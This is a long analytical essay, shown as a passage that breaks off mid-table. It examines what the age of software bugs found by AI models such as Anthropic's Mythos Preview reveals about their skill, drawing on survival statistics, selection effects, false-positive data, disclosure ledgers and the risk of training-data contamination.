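A bug with rate λ survives for t years with probability e^(−λt). At the start, the relative frequency of each rate is proportional to e^(−4λ). Multiplying the two gives e^(−(4+t)λ) for the bugs that are still there after t years. This is the same kind of distribution with 4 + t in place of 4, so the average rate among the survivors is

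expected rate = 1 / (4 + t)

A new bug has an expected rate of 1/4 per year. After 27 years, the expected rate is 1/31, about an eighth of that.

Half of all bugs in this example are gone after four years, but 13% of all bugs (4/31) last at least 27 years. If every bug had the same discovery rate and the median were still four years, less than 1% would last that long. So when discovery rates vary this much, a bug's old age is good evidence that its discovery rate is low, but very old bugs are also fairly common.

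If discovery rates vary less from bug to bug, a bug's age is weaker evidence of how hard it was to find. Raising the shape parameter from 1 to 10, with the same four-year median, makes the rates much more alike. Surviving for 27 years then lowers a bug's expected discovery rate only from about 0.18 to 0.12 per year.

The evidence on how much real discovery rates vary is mixed. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the lifetimes in their data closely follow the curve that a single constant rate would produce. They also found no reliable difference in lifetime between types of vulnerability within the projects they tested, and they suggest that people find a project's vulnerabilities in random order. If that were true at every age, a long life would be pure luck. But their curve fits well only up to about 5,000 days (nearly 14 years), so it is weak evidence about a bug that lasted 27 years.

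Other data fit a single rate less well. Half of the OpenBSD vulnerabilities that Shi and colleagues studied were gone after 477 days, and 90% were gone after 7.3 years. A single rate would predict about 4.3 years for 90% to be gone, and the gamma model with shape 1 would predict nearly 12. For Linux, a single rate and a median of 0.7 years would mean that people found more than 99% of bugs within five years. They found 86.5%, close to the 88% that the gamma model predicts. Qu (2026), in *Who Writes the Bugs?*, also reports that race conditions, bugs that depend on the exact timing of events, last more than twice as long as other types.

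These comparisons are rough, because they leave out bugs that nobody has found and the Linux figures include many harmless ones. Discovery rates probably still differ a good deal between bugs, so surviving for 27 years is evidence that a bug had a low rate. The exact age matters less. In the gamma model, FFmpeg's bug has an expected rate of 0.05 per year if it is 16 years old and about 0.04 if it is 23.

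### Hard to find, or rarely looked for?

A low discovery rate doesn't have to mean a difficult bug. The rate is roughly the amount of attention the code gets multiplied by how easy the bug is to detect:

discovery rate ≈ attention × ease of detection

Suppose skilled reviewers read one piece of code closely ten times a year, and each reading has a 0.3% chance of revealing its bug. Another piece of code gets one close reading every ten years, but that reading has a 30% chance of revealing its bug. Both bugs have a discovery rate of 0.03 per year, so they are equally likely to reach the age of 27, even though the first is a hundred times harder to spot in a single reading. A model that finds the first bug in one reading has done something remarkable, but a model that finds the second may be no better than an ordinary reviewer who happened to open the right file.

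People's attention to software changes over time, and discoveries change with it. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) studied 700 releases of 38 popular programs. In 62% of releases, the first vulnerability took longer to appear after release than the second took after the first. If people searched equally hard throughout and found the easy bugs first, the first vulnerability should usually have appeared faster than the second. Clark and colleagues call the quiet period after release the honeymoon, and its median length was 110 days.

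Clark and colleagues think the main reason is familiarity, since people have to learn how a program works before they can find its flaws. In 77% of cases, the first vulnerability found in a release had already been in an earlier version. They argue that such bugs can't have been easy to find, or somebody would have found them before the new release. That is plausible, but people may also have been paying more attention by then. Clark and colleagues suggest that one discovery may lead to others, because it is a sign that the program is weak.

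Neuhaus and Plattner found in *Software Security Economics* (2012) that the number of people fixing vulnerabilities in Mozilla's software and in the web server Tomcat rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. This could mean that more people find more bugs, or just that more bugs need more people to fix them. Ozment and Schechter found a more suggestive pattern in OpenBSD. Code added in version 2.4 had about 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with fewer than nine in the original code. They suspect that the new code attracted bug hunters because it included OpenSSL and another security program, but it may also just have been worse.

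In Linux, bugs in the drivers for CAN bus, a network used mainly in vehicles, lasted 4.2 years on average, twice as long as kernel bugs in general. Fewer people probably read those drivers than read the core kernel, and the drivers may also be harder to test. By contrast, Pebblebed's *Who Writes the Bugs?* credits one developer, Chris Wilson, with 1,242 fixes to bugs that were half a year old on average. Wilson may be unusually good at finding bugs, or may spend more time than most developers on recent code.

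Changes in attention also weaken the gamma example, which assumes that each bug's rate stays the same for its whole life. Interest in a piece of code can fade once it is old and seems to work. If reviewers studied some code for three years and then left it alone for 24, a 27-year-old bug in it would have survived only three years of searching. Its expected rate once reviewers started searching again would be 1/7, or about 0.14 per year, more than four times the figure for a bug that had survived 27 years of steady attention.

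Years of serious searching would be a better measure than age, but nobody records them. In the mailing-list post *On product vulnerability history and vulnerability complexity*, Christey (2006) suggested judging software by how extensively people had audited it, who they were, and how complex its known flaws were, rather than by how many bugs it had had. The same questions apply to a single old bug. OpenBSD's bug was complex, because the crash required two separate errors and an unusual input. It is harder to judge how much auditing the code had received. Ozment and Schechter counted ten vulnerabilities between 1998 and 2005 in the directory that holds the kernel's TCP code, so people were finding flaws nearby, but that doesn't show whether any of them had worked through the code for selective acknowledgement.

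## Had anyone looked closely at the code?

Announcements of old bugs often describe how carefully people had examined the whole program. Anthropic, for instance, introduced OpenBSD as "an operating system known primarily for its security". Scrutiny of the faulty function itself, with a method that could have exposed the flaw, is what matters. There is decent evidence of this for some of the announced bugs, but the evidence suggests that others were in neglected code.

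### The ImageMagick precedent

Experts have badly overestimated how well a program had been tested. ImageMagick and its offshoot GraphicsMagick are popular libraries for editing images. In *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick*, Gaynor describes adding ImageMagick to Google's OSS-Fuzz service with Paul Kehrer in December 2017, and GraphicsMagick two months later. Both libraries had already been widely fuzzed and audited. The security researcher Hanno Böck had observed that ImageMagick was once an easy target but had "no more trivial to find fuzzing issues" after a review by Google. OSS-Fuzz found new security bugs in each library within hours of its being added. The total for the two eventually passed 425, of varying severity.

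Gaynor attributes this mostly to OSS-Fuzz's thoroughness. Each library has more than 100 decoders, one for each image format it can read, and OSS-Fuzz tested every decoder separately. By Gaynor's rough measurement, each test had about 30 processor cores, or more than 3,000 per library. Earlier testers might have rented one large machine for a week. OSS-Fuzz also ran indefinitely, using a fresh copy of the software each day, so it could get further into the code whenever the developers fixed something that had been blocking it.

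The choice of sanitizer also mattered. Most fuzzing at the time used one that detects when a program writes outside its memory or uses memory it has already freed. It doesn't detect when a program reads memory that hasn't been written to yet. Chris Evans had shown that a flaw of this kind in ImageMagick could leak secret data. A second sanitizer does detect these reads, but testers often skipped it because it required rebuilding every library the program used. Without it, they could run a faulty line with an input that triggered the bug and see nothing wrong.

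OSS-Fuzz had no special insight into image libraries. Anyone who judged its skill by how long the bugs had survived would have overrated it, because much of its advantage came from computing power and persistence. ImageMagick is an unusually large target, so the same may not be true of a small, carefully written kernel. But Böck knew the field well and was still wrong about how much remained to be found, so it is reasonable to ask for details when an announcement describes code as heavily tested.

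### The server firmware bug

EDK II is open-source code that most hardware makers use to build their firmware, the software that runs first when a computer switches on. The bug CVE-2026-97631 is in the part that lets a machine load its operating system over a network, which companies do when they set up many servers at once. During this process, the firmware copies incoming network error messages into a 504-byte space. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* that when a message is too long, the code copies the number of bytes over the limit instead of the number that still fit, so the message can spill into neighbouring memory.

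An attacker has to reach the machine during the short time it is booting over the network. They can then always crash it, and if they know the exact firmware version, they can run code before the operating system loads. In a lab, Google's researchers used the flaw to get past Secure Boot, which is supposed to stop a machine from starting unapproved software. TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10 and published its advisory on October 22, 2026. Hardware makers still have to build the fix into their own firmware, and Anthropic warns that this could take months.

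The Hacker News first reported that the bug was 16 years old. It counted from November 2010, when new code brought the bug into the firmware's support for IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. Google and Anthropic trace the faulty calculation to April 2008.

According to Faisal, Anthropic says maintainers had revised the code four times, security auditors had reviewed it, and fuzzing projects had targeted it. Even so, the code may not have received much scrutiny.

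Suppose each maintainer who made one of the four revisions had a 30% chance of noticing the mistake. The chance that all four missed it would be 0.7⁴, or about 24%. If the mistake was much harder to see and each maintainer had only a 5% chance, the figure would be 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The bug's survival therefore favours the harder-to-see mistake, but only by a factor of about 3.4. After 20 readings, the two figures would be less than 0.1% and about 36%, and survival would be strong evidence that the bug was hard to see. The code probably had fewer than four close readings, because someone who edits a file for another reason may never study the faulty loop, and people tend to trust code that colleagues have already checked.

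The fuzzing is hard to judge without knowing whether any harness reached the loop. FFmpeg's bug needed a frame with 65,536 slices, but this one needs only an overlong message, which fuzzers produce all the time. Most likely, no harness passed such messages to the loop with a suitable sanitizer running, since one that did would probably have found the bug quickly.

The best evidence that skilled people had looked nearby is PixieFail, a set of nine flaws in the same networking package that became public in January 2024. The flaws were in the package's IPv6 code, which had contained a copy of the faulty calculation since 2010. The people who found them missed that copy. But a package that still had nine such flaws in 2024 can't have been examined very thoroughly before then.

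When Google and Anthropic found the bug, the package had been without a designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 TianoCore had ranked it as the unmaintained package most in need of attention. EDK II's published list of maintainers at the time showed three reviewers for it, who could comment on changes but couldn't add them to the code. Somebody was presumably in charge of the package for about the first 15 of the bug's 18 years, so the missing maintainer explains little of why the bug lasted so long. The Hacker News's description of "code nobody owned" applies only to about the last three years.

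Faisal writes that the model considered abnormally large error messages, which human reviewers tend to overlook. That is hard to believe as a general claim, because security reviewers learn early to ask whether an input can be too long. Reviewers may instead have seen that the loop checks for the 504-byte limit, assumed that the check worked, and skipped the arithmetic.

A few capable people probably had a fair chance to notice this bug over 18 years and didn't, so it was harder to find than a bug in code nobody had ever opened. But the code received much less than the decades of intense scrutiny that "audited" may suggest.

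### Two finds in four months

Google's firmware security team found the bug in May 2026 with a system built on its Gemini models. Before an engineer sees a report, the system cross-checks possible bugs, removes duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Anthropic's unreleased research model found the same bug in early September and also wrote a fix, which the company's researchers checked and TianoCore's developers then refined. The public advisory was still more than a month away, so neither team could simply have read about the bug. Faisal describes the two finds as weeks apart, but the dates in The Hacker News are about four months apart.

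The double find is a striking coincidence after 18 years without a discovery. A bug with a discovery rate of 0.05 per year has less than a 2% chance of being found in any given four months, so the search had clearly changed by 2026. The discovery rate depends on both attention and ease of detection, and a change in either could explain the two finds. Both companies were running models over large amounts of old code, including code that few people would have chosen to read. The models may also have been better than people at spotting this kind of mistake.

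The companies' choices of where to search may not have been independent either. PixieFail had already shown that the package was weak, and TianoCore's ranking in February had shown that it needed help. Both companies could have chosen it for those reasons.

A method that ecologists use to count animals would reveal more. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. For bugs, the estimate is

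N ≈ (m × n) / k

where m and n are the numbers of bugs that two independent searches found, k is the number they have in common, and N is the estimated number that such searches could find. If Google and Anthropic had each found 20 bugs in the package and shared ten, there would be about 40 in total, and each search would have caught half of them. If they had shared only one, there would be about 400, and each search would have caught 5%. A single shared bug thus means very different things depending on how many others each company found, and the published accounts of the double find don't give those numbers.

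The formula also assumes that every bug is equally easy to find, but easier bugs are more likely to turn up in both searches. So a bug that two different systems found within months is probably not among the hardest that current models can find, though it may still have been hard for people.

Google's system had found the flaw first. Anthropic treats this overlap as a warning that others with similar tools could have found it too. That seems right, and defenders should take the warning seriously. But the overlap also weakens the discovery as evidence that Anthropic's model has an unusual skill.

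### Four flaws in laboratory software

EPICS is control software for particle accelerators and other large scientific facilities. Four flaws in it became public in October 2026. They had existed for between 14.5 and 31.5 years, and Cipher, an AI research system from Causal Security, found them in three hours and 49 minutes. Those figures come from Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, one of two security vendor employees whose comments The IT Nerd published.

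Krell traces the flaws to the priorities of engineers who have to keep a particle beam stable for decades. They care most about predictability and uptime, which Krell thinks led them to manage memory by hand and keep old, fixed data formats. EPICS also grants permissions based on the identity of the user and the computer, without cryptographic proof. In a system that trusts its own network this much, a memory error may have seemed minor. The facilities keep the same version for years because updating it means stopping experiments.

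These priorities explain why EPICS had such flaws better than they explain why nobody had reported them. Krell's remarks on security testing suggest a reason. Auditing unfamiliar software used to take a researcher months and yield only a handful of CVE entries, so attackers and defenders both concentrated on famous products. Cipher started with no knowledge of EPICS and found a serious memory error in an afternoon. Roland Lindsey of Finite State has a blunter explanation for owners of firmware and other software who have seen no such flaws: "you haven't looked." Krell and Lindsey both work for companies that benefit if customers worry about undiscovered bugs, but it is plausible that few outsiders had searched EPICS.

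If these bugs had been extremely hard to find, four of them would be unlikely to turn up in one afternoon. An afternoon can still involve a lot of computing, since a system can run many copies of a model at once, and Krell doesn't say how much was used. Still, the oldest bug in the recent announcements seems to be weaker evidence of skill than several younger ones. Cipher showed that an AI system can check software with so little effort that it becomes practical to examine code nobody had thought worth the trouble. That ability is valuable, but somewhat different from finding bugs that experts had missed.

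### A 23-year-old bug in Linux

Neglect is a less convincing explanation for long-dormant bugs in Linux. The Linux kernel runs on most web servers and phones, so criminals, intelligence agencies and paid researchers have had good reasons to search it for decades. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic told a security conference about several Linux flaws that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, including one that an attacker could exploit over a network.

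*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* (Lynch, 2026) describes the flaw, which was in the kernel's server for NFS, a system for sharing files between computers. The server keeps a copy of its last reply in case it has to send it again. In 2003, a developer set aside 112 bytes for this copy, enough for the largest reply it then had to hold, and noted that file locking would come "soon". Once locking was added, a reply could include a long name for the lock's holder and exceed a thousand bytes. When the server copied such a reply, it wrote past the end of the space.

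Lynch dates the bug to March 2003, but the change Lynch quotes is from September 22 of that year, and that change did no harm until locking was added. The bug is therefore slightly less than 23 years old. More importantly, each change looks reasonable on its own. To see the problem, a reviewer of the locking code had to remember or look up a size chosen earlier for a different purpose. This could explain how several competent people read the code and missed the bug without being careless.

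Carlini said of such flaws, "I have never found one of these in my life before", and then reported having several. This is better evidence than the bug's age, because it compares what one person could find with and without the model. The comparison isn't controlled, though. Carlini works for the company that makes the model, is best known for research on attacks against machine-learning systems, and didn't say how much time had gone into searching the kernel by hand.

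The kernel's maintainers also noticed a change. InfoQ's *Claude Code Used to Find Remotely Exploitable Linux Kernel Vulnerability* reports that, according to Willy Tarreau, the kernel's security list used to receive two or three reports a week and was now getting five to ten a day, most of them correct. That is at least a tenfold increase. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, said that "the world switched" about a month before. Interest in kernel flaws was already high, so new enthusiasm is unlikely to explain the whole increase. The new tools probably made each hour of searching far more productive. The increase is stronger evidence of the models' usefulness than the NFS bug is, because it covers many bugs that weren't chosen for a talk.

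Still, this code may not have been under intense scrutiny for all of its 23 years in Linux. The kernel is enormous, and people examine some parts much more than others, as the long-lived bugs in its vehicle-network drivers suggest. Many Linux machines don't act as NFS servers, and those that do are often on internal networks, where an outside attacker can't reach them directly. Attackers searching the kernel for bugs may have preferred parts that gave them access to more machines.

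Attackers also have a reason to keep quiet about the flaws they find. A defender usually reports a flaw so that it gets fixed, while a spy agency may keep it secret and use it for years. Nobody is known to have found the NFS bug before 2026, but surviving for years in a valuable target doesn't prove that nobody did. Years of searching are better evidence that a bug was hard to find when the searchers publish what they discover.

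### When an auditor had already seen the problem

The PHP flaws that became public in October 2026 had a different history. Mihail Kirov, who wrote Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, had audited PHP's core two years earlier, in what Kirov describes as its first external audit in years. The audit reported two problems in exactly the part of the engine where the flaws were, and classed one of them as a crash. In 2026, three teams independently turned the same defect into a working attack within six weeks. "The code never changed. The cost of looking at it did", Tolmo's summary concludes. (Tolmo sells AI agents for security testing, so this conclusion is also good for business.)

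Somebody had looked closely at this code and found the defect, but had not recognised how much an attacker could do with it. Recognising that was part of the achievement in 2026. Calling it a bug that "humans missed for decades" leaves out the earlier discovery and may also overstate the bug's age. Tolmo says the flaws affect versions of PHP released since 2012, which would make them about 14 years old.

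### What an announcement should state

A few details would help readers judge how closely people had examined the code:

- **The function's own history.** This means when someone wrote the faulty code, how often people had changed it since, and whether anyone was responsible for it. A change to a comment shouldn't count as a review.
- **Audits that covered it.** Their dates, scope and findings matter, because an auditor may have spent a week on the whole program and five minutes on this file. If an earlier audit reported something similar, readers should know.
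- **The fuzzing it received.** The important facts are whether a harness reached the function with inputs that could trigger the flaw, how long it ran, and which sanitizers were on.
- **Earlier flaws nearby.** Several recent ones suggest that skilled people had been searching there, but also that the code was in poor condition.
- **Other people who found the same bug.** Dates matter here, as do the tools each team used and the number of other bugs it found in the same code.

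Much of this information is easy to provide. Open-source projects usually keep a public record of every change, and auditors often publish their scope. Anthropic's account of the firmware bug already includes the four revisions and the missing maintainer, which is more useful than a remark about a system's reputation. If nobody knows whether an audit or a fuzzer covered the function, whoever announces the bug can say so, and readers can give the bug's age less weight.

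## How do the announced bugs differ from everything the search produced?

Anthropic found the OpenBSD bug over about a thousand runs of its scaffold. The announcement focused on the run that succeeded, but judging the model fairly also requires knowing what the other runs produced and how Anthropic selected this bug from all the results.

### From a thousand runs to one bug

The first selection is the choice of which software to scan. By May 2026, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects that much of the internet relies on. Schneier and David Lie argue in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that language models do best on code that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source programs, and probably do worse on medical devices or industrial control systems. The EPICS flaws suggest that AI systems can find bugs in at least some obscure software, but success on famous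 programs doesn't guarantee success on obscure ones.

Carlini and colleagues report that, within each project, the model rates every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain an interesting bug, and the search starts with the highest-rated files. The scaffold's filter for trivial reports and human review then narrow the results. Anthropic keeps details of the remaining bugs private until maintainers have had time to fix them, and the researchers choose examples from those they are free to discuss. In April, they described three zero-days in detail because they found them "particularly interesting".

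Each step makes sense, since overwhelming maintainers with trivial reports helps nobody. But after so many rounds of selection, the bug featured most prominently in the announcement can't be typical of what the search found.

The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the famous bug cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this number "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A better estimate of the bug's cost is the $20,000 for all the runs, minus whatever the other findings were worth.

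A single run's chance of finding the bug is harder to estimate, because the runs concentrated on different files and Carlini and colleagues don't give the number of runs for each file. If all thousand runs had the same chance and exactly one found the bug, that chance would probably be between 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 180. But if only five runs looked at the file with the bug and one of them found it, that would be a respectable success rate.

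Carlini and colleagues call this bug the most critical one they found in OpenBSD. It lets an attacker crash a machine but apparently not take it over, so the several dozen other findings were presumably no more serious.

The embargo may have made the April examples look less impressive than they should have. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so the researchers had few to choose from. Bugs with quick repairs and responsive maintainers were more likely to be among them. The fix for OpenBSD's bug, for example, needed only three new lines of code. Anthropic wrote that the attacks it could discuss were the simplest it had. That may well be true, but readers couldn't check it in April.

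Anthropic also reported a failure, which makes the announcement more informative than a list of successes. Mythos Preview found Linux kernel flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but several thousand scans produced no working remote attack because of the kernel's other defences. The model did produce attacks for someone who already had an account on the machine.

### How old should the oldest bug be?

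Carlini and colleagues introduced the OpenBSD bug as "the oldest we have found so far". The oldest of a large number of bugs will be very old even if the search is no better at finding old bugs than new ones.

Suppose that bug lifetimes follow an exponential curve with a mean of four years, close to the average of 4.1 years that Alexopoulos and colleagues estimated. The expected age of the oldest of n bugs is then

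4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

To see why, suppose n bugs appear on the same day and disappear as people find them. The first disappears after 4/n years on average. Because lifetimes are exponential, each remaining bug is still expected to last four more years, however old it is, so the next one disappears after another 4/(n − 1) years on average. This continues until one bug is left, which lasts another four years on average. Adding these waits gives the formula.

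| Number of bugs | Expected age of the oldest |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 years |
| 10 | 12 years |
| 100 | 21 years |
| 1,000 | 30 years |
| 5,000 | 36 years |

In this model, finding ten times as many bugs adds about nine years to the expected age of the oldest one. By April, Anthropic was counting its finds in the thousands, so the 27-year-old bug it featured most prominently is roughly what you would expect from a large sample of ordinary bugs. The model also predicts that a thousand ordinary bugs would include about 80 more than ten years old and about seven more than twenty. Carlini and colleagues wrote that many of their finds were "ten or twenty years old", which roughly fits that prediction.

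The four-year average comes from bugs that people have already found, while a new search samples the ones they haven't. With an exponential curve this makes no difference, as long as programmers add bugs at a steady rate. But if discovery rates vary a lot, as in the earlier gamma example, the undiscovered bugs will tend to be older. About 4% of those in a 30-year-old program would then be at least 27 years old, so we would expect one that old among only about two dozen finds.

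The choice of model matters if we count only the OpenBSD finds. With 50 bugs, the chance that at least one is 27 or more years old is about 6% in the exponential model and nearly 90% in the gamma model. So whether the bug's age is surprising depends heavily on how much discovery rates vary, which nobody knows precisely.

The age of the code also limits how old a bug can be, however many bugs a search finds. OpenBSD's famous bug is about as old as the selective acknowledgement code that contains it.

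Once you know how many bugs a search found and how old the code was, you learn little more from the age of the oldest bug. The number of bugs found is more impressive than that age, provided most of the bugs are real.

### How many reports were false alarms?

Schneier and Lie complain that Anthropic has shown the public "a highlight reel of spectacular successes". They argue that nobody can tell whether the examples are representative without knowing how often the model's unfiltered reports are wrong. They also mention independent research, which found that similar models that detect nearly every real bug also report plausible flaws in code that has none.

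Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, of which ten are vulnerable. One model reports eight of those ten, plus 20 harmless functions. Another reports the same eight, plus 2,000 harmless ones. Either model's developer could announce the same eight bugs. But the second model's users would have to pick them out of 2,008 reports, and most of the credit would belong to whoever did that sorting.

When Schneier and Lie wrote this in April, Anthropic had published little about accuracy beyond a comparison of severity ratings for 198 reports. It has published much more since. Of the findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, reviewers had assessed 1,752 by May 22, and 90.6% were real. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2, covering Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

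| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that the firms confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reports to maintainers after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Reports to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Findings that maintainers have patched | 629 |

The firms reviewed a sample of more than 6,000 findings and confirmed 94.2% of them. This answers much of the objection, because a sample that large would have revealed whether the models mostly produced nonsense.

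However, the firms have reviewed only about 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritizes the ones that seem most severe. The share of real bugs could be much lower among the rest. If only half of the other 31,590 were real, the overall rate would be 57%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) also uses a generous definition of "real" that includes duplicates and bugs the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

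More evidence comes from Anthropic's partners, the roughly 50 organisations that received early access to Mythos Preview. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its own systems, and Anthropic reports that Cloudflare's team considered the false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic chose which partners to quote, but Cloudflare was well placed to judge because its staff had to deal with any false alarms.

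Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, is more sceptical. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, and examined Anthropic's public list of findings almost five months after the launch. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, while maintainers had fixed 202. The withdrawals led Garrity to doubt the true-positive rate, which Anthropic then put at 91.4%. Garrity also noted that a scan of curl had produced five reports but only one confirmed vulnerability.

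The 245 withdrawals are weak evidence for that doubt. Anthropic withdraws an entry if the finding was wrong, but also if somebody already knew about the bug or if an edit to the description means the finding needs a new entry. Without a breakdown, we can't tell how many of the withdrawn findings were wrong.

Duplicates are a clearer problem. The number of findings that Anthropic said it had reported fell between October and November, because it stopped counting some that it had withdrawn and many that it had discovered were duplicates of its other findings. This correction is to Anthropic's credit, but it is also a reason to treat the larger number of unreviewed candidates with caution, since they could include far fewer distinct bugs than the total suggests.

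### Where are the public records?

If Anthropic's models found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, thousands of public records should eventually appear. VulnCheck looked for these records on April 15, about a week after the announcement, and found 75 CVE records that mentioned Anthropic. Of these, 35 described flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in products connected to them. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators, and 28 of those were for Firefox flaws. Only one, for the FreeBSD flaw, was explicitly attributable to Project Glasswing, the programme Anthropic launched with Mythos Preview.

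Such a low number was almost inevitable a week after the launch, because most of the finds were still under embargo and, as VulnCheck points out, CVE records have no standard way to credit a discovery. The count also missed at least one real find, the OpenBSD bug, which VulnCheck listed as still awaiting a patch although OpenBSD had issued one in March. Epoch AI, a research group that studied a spike in CVEs from 21 major organisations, notes that such counts also leave out bugs that haven't been disclosed yet.

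The embargo became a weaker excuse as the year went on. In May, Coopersmith (2026) shared Anthropic's first totals with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports and patched 97 of them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the data "fishy" and complained that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it. In August, Garrity was asked on the podcast Open Source Security (2026) where all the vulnerabilities were, since they should have been going public by then.

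By November 2, maintainers had patched 629 findings. This was far more than in April, but only about 12% of the findings Anthropic had reported and less than 2% of all candidates. By then, Anthropic had also counted 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub security advisories, and some findings had both.

Recent reports that maintainers haven't had time to deal with don't account for all of this. Even if all 629 patches fixed bugs that Anthropic had reported by May 22, maintainers would have patched only about 39% of those early reports after more than five months. Some of the others may have been duplicates, and Anthropic thinks it misses some patches because maintainers don't always announce them. Still, many bugs have evidently waited much longer than the usual 90 days.

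Anthropic blames a shortage of people. Somebody has to reproduce each bug, write a report and design a repair, and some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down. This is plausible, especially for volunteers who were already dealing with many poor AI-written reports. But maintainers also have to decide what to fix first, and some of the reported bugs may not seem urgent to them. The number of patches is therefore a poor measure of how many real bugs the models found, though it may be a better guide to how many somebody has thought worth fixing so far.

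The delay also gives other people time to find the same bugs. Garrity found 18 cases in which the patch came before Anthropic's report. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity also mentions an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE had found and provided a fix for well before Anthropic reported it. Anthropic's models were not the only way to find these bugs or the server firmware bug that Google found first.

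### Evidence in a sealed envelope

Anthropic could not publish the details of unpatched bugs in April without helping attackers, so it used hash commitments instead. A hash function turns any document into a short string of characters. Changing one letter of the document completely changes the string, and with a good function nobody can recover the document from the string or write a second document that produces the same one. Anthropic can therefore publish the string now and the document later, and anyone can check that the two match, which shows that Anthropic hasn't changed the document in between.

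The April post included 15 of these hashes, for documents describing attacks on web browsers, a way past a phone's lock screen and flaws in encryption libraries, among other things. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. On July 17 the post still showed the hashes rather than links to the documents, although the deadline may not have passed for all of them.

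A commitment prevents its author from inventing a find afterwards, but it doesn't prove that the find is any good. Carlini and colleagues admit that the files "could be empty". A commitment also doesn't prevent its author from revealing only the successes. Someone could seal a thousand predictions about the stock market, open only the ten that came true, and seem highly skilled, because readers wouldn't know about the other 990.

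The public ledger that Anthropic launched on May 22 deals with this problem better than the April post did. By November it had 7,349 entries, each with the hash of one finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic says it never removes a hash, even when it withdraws the finding, so readers can count the findings that remain undisclosed, though not the candidates that never reached the ledger or the runs that found nothing.

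Two dates in Anthropic's ledger entry for the FreeBSD flaw, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN*, conflict with other evidence. The entry gives March 20 as the date of the commitment, but the document behind the hash contains a creation time of May 14, so Anthropic can't have computed the hash before then. By May 14, the flaw had been public for seven weeks. The entry also gives June 2 as the day Anthropic revealed the finding, but Garrity wrote a week later that the flaw was missing from the ledger.

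Anthropic warns that the commitment date comes from its own records and can be earlier than the hash, so a gap between the two is no reason to suspect wrongdoing. FreeBSD's March 25 patch is much better evidence of when the bug was found. For a bug that is still secret, though, the date that matters is when the hash first appeared in public, and outsiders can prove that date only if someone saved a copy of the page.

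Hundreds of published advisories have now confirmed that many of the finds were real. One describes a flaw in Firecracker, a program for running virtual machines, that resembles an unnamed flaw from the April post. Only the document whose hash was published in April would show whether the two flaws are the same.

### Doing it once and doing it reliably

Anthropic's defenders can reply that selection doesn't matter if the question is what the model is able to do. The OpenBSD bug was real, Mythos Preview found it, and OpenBSD fixed it. One verified find is enough to show that the model can find a bug like this, even if many other runs failed.

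That reply is correct, and for some purposes it's enough that a model can sometimes find a bug. An attacker who spends $20,000 on a thousand runs can get into a bank if one run finds a way in, even if the other 999 fail.

But a company that uses a model to check its own software needs to know how many bugs the model will miss, and a single success is very little evidence of that. If we count the whole OpenBSD search as one successful attempt, the result is statistically compatible with any success rate from about 2.5% to 100%. Even that range is too optimistic, because OpenBSD became the example after the search had succeeded. With more than a thousand projects to choose from, Anthropic would probably have had a striking bug to show even if most of its searches had gone badly.

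Results from whole programmes are better evidence of reliability than flagship bugs. Anthropic reported in May that most of its partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their own software. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Several partners also said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic selected these organisations, and some of the increase probably reflects extra effort. But a model that succeeded only occasionally, by chance, would be unlikely to find hundreds of vulnerabilities each for most of about 50 organisations.

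There is less evidence for the most spectacular abilities. In *Anthropic, Mythos, and the Dark Reality No One Is Talking About*, Jericho (2026), who has long experience with vulnerability databases, considers attacks that combine several Linux flaws impressive if Anthropic's account is true, but wants "real-world examples, plural" before being awed. Anthropic said it had nearly a dozen, most of them unpatched or only recently patched at the time.

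Even hundreds of confirmed bugs don't show how many vulnerabilities the model missed, because nobody has a complete list of the vulnerabilities in real software. Miss rates are easier to measure on code with known flaws.

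## Could the model have known the answer from its training data?

Testing a model on code with known flaws lets researchers count the ones it misses, but the model may simply remember a published flaw. That concern led Anthropic to use zero-days. Carlini and colleagues say a model can't find a zero-day by recalling it, and Mythos Preview had no internet access, so it couldn't look anything up.

Cutting off a model's internet access doesn't change what was in its training data. Researchers call it contamination when that data contains a test's answer, or something close to it. Even if nobody had described the exact bug, somebody may have described a similar one, and the more similar it was, the weaker the evidence of skill.

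### Five degrees of prior knowledge

| What was already public | What the model still had to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The bug itself, in a report that people ignored | Remember the report and see that it was right | None established |
| Part of the bug, such as an incomplete report or a suspicious change to the code | Work out the rest | Possibly the PHP flaws |
| A sibling bug, meaning the same flaw in related or copied code | Recognise the flaw in a new place | The FreeBSD bug |
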